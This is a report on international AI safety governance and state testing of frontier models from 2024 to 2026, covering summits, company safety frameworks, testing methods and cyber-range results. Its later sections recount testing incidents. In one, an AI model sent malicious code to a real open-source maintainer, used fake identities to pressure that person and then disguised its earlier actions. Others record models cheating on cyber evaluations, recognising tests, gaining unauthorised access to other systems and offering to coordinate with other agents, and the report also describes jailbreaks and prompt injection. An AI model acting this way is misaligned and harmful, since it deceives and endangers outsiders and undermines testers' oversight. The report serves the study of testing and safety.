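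The companies had said they would keep their voluntary commitments until regulation took over. The commitments outlasted the executive order, whose revocation put off that regulation indefinitely. But the administration that had obtained them had left office, and its successor had little reason to remind the companies of them.

The Defense Production Act remained available. In February 2026 Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two Democratic senators objected that Congress had passed the Act for emergencies and national security. Republicans had made a similar argument against Biden two years earlier.

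## Summits after Bletchley, and the turn from safety to security, 2024 to early 2026

Britain and South Korea hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised there to decide in advance at what level of risk they would not release a model. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. That same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

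### What companies promised in Seoul

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. The company would explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and monitor how close its models came to them. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy the model at all (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

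Much of the rest closely repeated the 2023 White House commitments, including red-teaming, protection of model weights and labels for AI-generated sound and images. The thresholds were new, and so were some of the signatories. The new signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* included Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea.

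The arrangement's weakness is that the same company sets the threshold, measures its model against it and decides whether its precautions are good enough. Governments would have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as groundwork for national regulation.

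In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of the four developers that agreed at Bletchley to pre-deployment testing had still not given UK AISI access for it. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

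Twenty-seven countries and the EU also agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight or help terrorists make a chemical weapon. They wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China took part in the talks but did not sign. The Paris statement set no such thresholds, which left the companies to use their own.

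### How many companies published a framework

Four more companies had joined by February 2025: Magic and Nvidia from the US, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. Of the 20 signatories, 12 published a safety framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the nonprofit METR (formerly ARC Evals). Ten of those 12 were among the original 16.

Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Most of the companies that followed through were American, although Sunak had called it a "world first" that companies from so many parts of the world agreed to the same commitments.

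The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that 10 of the original 16 companies had not fully met the commitments. It gave its best grade, a B-, to Anthropic. Even the companies that had published a framework had set vague thresholds, according to the group's press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

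*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was the central promise in Seoul. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Companies also tend to write that they "may consider" a pause, and several judge their own risk relative to competitors' actions, which could lower standards across the whole industry at once.

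These scores are low partly because the criteria are strict. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, based them on an ideal framework that one of them had helped to design, and few young industries would do well if compared with nuclear power. But they also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so technical difficulty explains only part of the gap.

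Companies may not always follow their frameworks. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the example of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework, and that OpenAI evaded the rule. OpenAI has disputed this. Outsiders can hardly settle such disputes because the company both writes and interprets the rules.

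The frameworks have become more useful since legislators began relying on them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. However, Stelling and colleagues thought it was unclear what would count as a violation.

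### A network of state institutes

Ten countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to cooperate on the science of AI safety, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of this agreement and first met in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not members, and Kenya had joined since.

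The United States served as chair. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, told the meeting that it was not smart to advance AI as quickly as possible "just because we can", TIME reported. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier.

Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The largest American contribution, $3.8 million, was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year.

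The network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, multilingual ability and a tendency to make things up. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which covered testing across languages. The network presented it in Paris (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

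The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and the UK led the cybersecurity work. The fraud and privacy tests used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a hostile instruction planted in a file or website, or handled an ambiguous request safely.

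UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reported that the best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The best rate in an earlier test, which used only conversation, was about 99%. This comparison exaggerates the danger because an agent could also fail if it refused a harmless task or could not use its tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. The two tests also used different models and tasks.

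The testers cared more about methods than scores, and they found several problems with the tests. Language models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient. Agents sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. One agent completed a fake application for a social security number while advising that such exercises should stay within the law. In the cybersecurity tests, faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed.

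Even the write-ups contain an error, as they differ on which model became less accurate at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's answers more random. It is Model F in UK AISI's summary but Model E in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

The US did not take part in the third test, though it remained in the network. American officials attended the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), and the testers used software that CAISI had written. But in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK became the network's coordinator, and the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, British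 ministers said that the change reflected "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development.

The network completed its first guidance on good practice in the summer of 2026. As described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. It is useful to the people who run tests but gives governments no additional power to require them.

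### Paris: two refusals

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and energy use. The final statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, had 61 signatories, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. China signed it, but the US and the UK did not.

The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not say enough about harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

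Britain's complaint about clarity is hard to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration, which it drafted and which was no more specific about global governance. Its complaint about security is more believable, because the Paris summit was not about the catastrophic harm that signatories had warned of at Bletchley, and the British government was about to rebuild its own institute around security.

Many people suspected that Britain was following the US. Downing Street said it was "not aware of the US reasons or position", and a government source denied trying to curry favour, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the decision in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain had started the summits but was now one of two prominent countries that did not sign the closing text.

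The US declined to give formal reasons, the Law Gazette noted. American officials reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vance's speech was a better guide to the administration's thinking than any statement about the text. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. He warned against an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation and told other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW.

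Vance therefore did see some risks in AI. He talked about rivals who might control the technology and spy through it, whereas the Bletchley summit had focused on harm the technology might cause no matter who used it.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

India held the next summit, the first in the Global South, from February 16 to 20, 2026 (Nolan, 2026). Its main theme was spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. The US, the UK and China all endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration, according to ThePrint (2026).

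| Summit | Final text | Initial signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes |
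| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The New Delhi declaration had a long list of signatories but contained no concrete commitments. It called for secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The US administration, which opposed international rules for AI, therefore had little to object to.

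*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to benefits. Countries with few computers and few AI companies had good reason to want that shift. It also meant that the summits no longer served the purpose Britain founded them for, and nobody had set up another meeting for heads of government to discuss the dangers of frontier models.

### Washington: from safety to dominance

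On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write a plan and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias".

The US AI Safety Institute's future was uncertain for the next four months. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the American delegation went to Paris without the institute's staff. In March, *WIRED* reported that NIST had removed mentions of AI safety and fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and had asked them to reduce ideological bias instead.

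On June 3, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, according to CIO Dive, yet he gave the centre a remit largely concerned with national security. It would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025) and look for hidden foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, found the language "somewhat contradictory".

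Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was also to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a new task that had little to do with testing. Combining the two roles puts CAISI in an awkward position in a network with the EU, whose rules American officials had in mind.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. Most of its 90 or so recommendations were about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI. But it also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and, as Biden's order had, for manufacturers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. It recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems, because even their developers do not fully know how they work. This is safety research, and its inclusion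 shows that the administration objected to the word "safety" and some of its associations more than to the whole subject.

However, the administration did not want binding rules, whether federal or state. Republicans in Congress tried in mid-2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. On December 11, Trump signed an order in which he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

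An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so California's SB 53 remained in force, but the order added to the uncertainty for companies and states. The federal government had dropped its own reporting requirement for frontier developers in January, and by December it was acting against the states that had begun to replace that requirement with their own. Federal officials argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. That is a sound argument for a single federal law, but Congress had not passed one.

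### London: the bill that did not come

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It won the election in July with a large majority. Two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, stated an intention to "establish the appropriate legislation" but included no AI bill.

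In autumn 2024 Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that a law in 2025 would make AI companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which had to wait for the next parliamentary session. At the beginning of 2026 there was still no bill, even in draft.

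The UK government's focus had shifted to growth. In January 2025 it accepted all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford, including much more public computing power and special zones for data centres. According to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, the government's plan for growth did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". Clifford did, however, recommend continued support for the AI Safety Institute.

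Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, three days after the Paris summit ended. He wrote to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it would concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (UK government (2025)). It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which others were dealing with. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office.

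The same announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy, even though the government's own institute had to test Anthropic's models.

### Whether the new names changed the work

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to Silicon Republic's *UK's AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. This was mostly true. The renaming barely changed three of the four areas that UK AISI had set out in November 2023: dangerous uses, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control. Work on the last of these grew when the Alignment Project began five months after the renaming.

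The change to the remaining area, effects on society, was smaller than it sounded. Bias was dropped, but the institute's researchers continued to study how well chatbots change people's political opinions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered both that and people's use of chatbots for emotional support. The OECD describes the renaming as broadening the mandate to include cyber threats, but the remit had covered cyberattacks from the start, and only crime was new.

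The growth in UK AISI's staff is further evidence that the government did not want to wind down the institute. It had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024 and more than 100 by the end of 2025.

The American change went deeper. CAISI stayed within NIST and remained the companies' main contact for testing, according to a NIST slide (2025). Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived. MacKenzie, writing in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, therefore saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In a second article, Carvao (2025) instead saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

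The publications support Carvao's view more than MacKenzie's. In late 2024 the old institute published a guide to reducing the risks of AI-generated content, such as sexual images and fraud, and reported with UK AISI on tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the evaluations CAISI published under its own name were of Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's in September. It continued to test American models, but the public heard much less about the results. CAISI also continued the technical work on methods, and the international network later built on a NIST guide to running benchmarks.

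### Is security the right part of safety to keep?

One argument for the narrower remit is that governments are well placed to test whether models can help people build weapons, because those tests require secret knowledge, as the British government had argued in 2023. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, most people will also agree that this is bad and that somebody should act. They disagree much more about when a chatbot's answer is biased.

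The turn to security can also be defended on political grounds. Republicans had come to associate work on bias and misinformation with censorship, so an institute known for such work might not have survived 2025. An institute that tested AI models for cyberattack risks could count on support from both parties. Britain faced less of this pressure at home, but it wanted its institute to keep working with the American one.

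Critics replied that the government was leaving people unprotected against harms that were already happening. Birtwistle was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with bias elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute added, in UKAuthority, that the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned, treats bias, discrimination and invasion of privacy as well-established harms.

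Kyle wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of such a body, while the Ada Lovelace Institute called it out of step with what people want. These claims may be compatible, since people can expect a security institute to work on security and still want somebody to check whether an AI system treats them fairly.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone else does that checking. Kyle had a point, because Britain's equality law and data protection regulator can deal with a biased recruitment tool better than a team of weapons specialists can. They are less suited to checking the general-purpose model inside the tool, and the bill that might have given someone that job had not appeared.

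## How the state institutes test models, and what they have found

UK AISI and CAISI need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so they start by negotiating with the developer. The institute's staff then give the model tasks they have prepared, grade its attempts and discuss the results with the developer. The public sees some of the results, often after the model has gone on sale.

### Getting hold of a model

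In its first year, UK AISI focused on models that were likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It planned to test them before and after release, as it explained in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In February 2024 it reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, and in April it agreed with its US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them.

The minimum access a developer can give a tester is the public interface that any paying customer uses, with all its filters on. If the product refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it. UK AISI therefore asks for more access for cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, as a "trusted testing partner" it can switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking.

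UK AISI's researchers had deeper access for an investigation in autumn 2026, when they could read each model's full chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts or answers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). UK AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems, to see what the monitors miss.

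Information about training seems harder to get. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's training had favoured finishing tasks over caution, but their evidence was indirect because they knew too little about how the company had trained the model.

An institute can test an open-weight model without this bargaining, because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which may partly explain why the evaluations CAISI published under its own name in 2025 were of Chinese models. CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without anyone's permission and without upsetting a company whose cooperation it wants.

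The two sides also have to agree on who may read the records. In the autumn investigation, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. Outsiders usually get a summary. The developer can use the results to fix a weakness, quote them in its own safety report, or do nothing.

### Building and grading the tests

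UK AISI spent thousands of hours in its first year building sets of tests for the areas it had chosen in 2023.

Written questions are the simplest kind of test. For its first published results, UK AISI (2024) gave models more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. Several models did roughly as well as people with PhD-level training.

The basic cybersecurity test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to retrieve it. The flag is the same every time, so a program can grade the answer. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers add a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the results. In 2024 the best models solved more than half of a set of challenges meant for high-school students.

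UK AISI sorts these tasks by the expertise a person would need to do them, from a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, up to an expert with deep knowledge of security. These labels are easy to understand but depend on somebody's judgement of how hard a task is, so UK AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone. In May 2026 it reported that this length was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

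Every score also depends on how many tokens, or fragments of text, testers let a model use in an attempt. The limit was 2.5 million for one set of 70 cyber tasks and 50 million for a set of harder ones. In 2026 UK AISI found that raising such limits changed both what the models could do and how fast the field appeared to be moving. A failure therefore shows only that the model failed with that scaffold and token limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that success proves a model has an ability, so tests can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum.

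A successful result can also be misleading, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only whether the model submitted the right flag will miss this, so somebody has to examine the record of what the model did, which can be enormous for a long run.

Capture-the-flag challenges are also too small and tidy to resemble a real attack, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. They seldom include anyone defending the system. UK AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks with different operating systems and sometimes defensive tools. An attacker in a range must complete a long chain of steps, and a mistake at any step can end the attempt.

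### Inspect

UK AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software it wrote and released as open source in April 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should work on them, and a scoring method. The instructions can include tools and multi-turn conversations. The scoring method can check for an exact match, such as the flag in a capture-the-flag task, or have another model judge a written answer. A tester can run the same test on a different model by changing one setting.

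In November 2024 UK AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. It later published tools for isolating agents from other computers and for searching the records of their runs. Publishing such tools may be one of the more effective ways for a government body with no regulatory power to influence how others test. The international network had found that small differences in method could change a result, and shared software removes some of those differences.

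### From the joint tests of 2024 to the Trends Report

The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. They published the Sonnet evaluation on November 19, 2024, about four weeks after that model's release, and the o1 evaluation on December 18, about two weeks after o1's release.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, reports that the Anthropic model, when given biological software, matched and sometimes surpassed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The group called this a terrible combination. That slightly overstates the danger of this model, since handling sequences is a routine part of biology and only one of many steps towards a weapon.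 The finding about safeguards was more worrying because anyone could have looked up the jailbreaks.

UK AISI found similar cybersecurity risks in both models, although o1 had trouble using its tools reliably, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Raconteur also reported that UK AISI had tested many more models but had published detailed evaluations of only these two.

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, filled part of that gap with results from two years of testing. Models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. Testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, but it was taking them longer. They needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a trick that works on a wide range of forbidden questions) for biological misuse on one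 model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This compares only two models, but it suggests that developers can make safeguards much stronger by spending money on them.

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, are less mature than tests of capability. UK AISI called it a "significantly harder scientific problem" to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance than to find out what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case. The study covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and a different kind caused trouble three months later.

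### Chinese and open-weight models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 compared three of the company's models with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government, a test that fits its new remit better than it fits the usual definitions of safety.

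The security results help anyone choosing a model, but how far Chinese developers lag behind matters more for national security. UK AISI examined this gap in July 2026 using its 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. Two recent open-weight models from China performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. According to UK AISI, the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

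The gap between closed American models and open-weight models matters because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. If the gap stayed the same, an ability that appeared in a closed American model in November 2026 would reach open-weight models between about March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because short tasks may not predict performance on a long attack. A joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

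UK AISI has studied removing dangerous material from training data as a possible safeguard for open models. In October 2026, it reported that this worked well and selectively for protein models, but that further training could undo it.

### The cyber ranges fall, April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, according to UK AISI. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

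OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. A later version of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. The table's figures for these two ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, although some press reports credit GPT-5.5 with two successes instead of three.

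| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company network, 32 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
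| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range was meant to last. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had not put there. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes how they did so without human help.

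GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, probably less than a security specialist earns in a day. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

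Several conditions made these attacks easier than real ones would be. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. No security team was on watch, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not mean a member of the public can break into a company's network just by using the released model.

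The result is still a large advance on April, when the best model completed a much easier range in 3 of 10 attempts. It is also a problem for UK AISI, whose chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once a model succeeds every time, a range can measure the next model's improvement only by time and cost. When UK AISI published its results, it had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results do not show how the latest models from Anthropic or Google compare.

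### A test that reached real people, July 2026

The most serious accident either institute has disclosed happened between July 25 and 28, 2026. UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one and ran seven models through them, 122 times in all. The developers' filters were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub and had created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI ended all the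 runs within an hour of the alert.

UK AISI then read the other runs. In 10 of the 122, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Those 17 occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

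UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. UK AISI had not told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. These mistakes are only part of the explanation, because in some runs Mythos 5 targeted outsiders even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge within the rules.

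UK AISI also stressed that the test conditions did not resemble public use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Mythos 5 ships without the filters built into Fable 5, the version on general sale, though Anthropic offers it only to invited users for defensive security work. The test conditions were therefore closer to normal use for Mythos 5 than they would be for most models.

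### The two reports of October

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on October 23. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026).

For UK AISI's report, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

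Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5's clearly invalid arguments about the maintainer always supported the conclusion that he or she was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, it often took a file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers have good evidence for this pattern, but the motive is their inference from it, which they could not confirm.

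They also put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between zero and 8%. Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training explains the difference, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

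The two organisations shared their findings as they worked, so their reports are not fully independent. UK AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, the nonprofit that tracks companies' safety frameworks, for outside review.

### The risk of testing itself

To find out how well a model can hack, testers want a capable model with no filters in a realistic environment, but that combination can produce a real attack if anything goes wrong. UK AISI and the companies could weigh that risk before the July test, but the maintainer on GitHub had not agreed to take part.

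One warning had come in April 2026, when UK AISI reported that an agent confined to its research platform had worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. In August the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

Private testers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside firm had built the tests, and the models were told that they had no internet access when, by mistake, they did. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

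After its own accident, UK AISI began checking about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. It no longer allows internet access by default and is adding live monitoring that can block an agent. UK AISI (2026) wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is the right standard, but tighter controls may make tests somewhat less realistic, which could lead testers to underestimate what a model can do.

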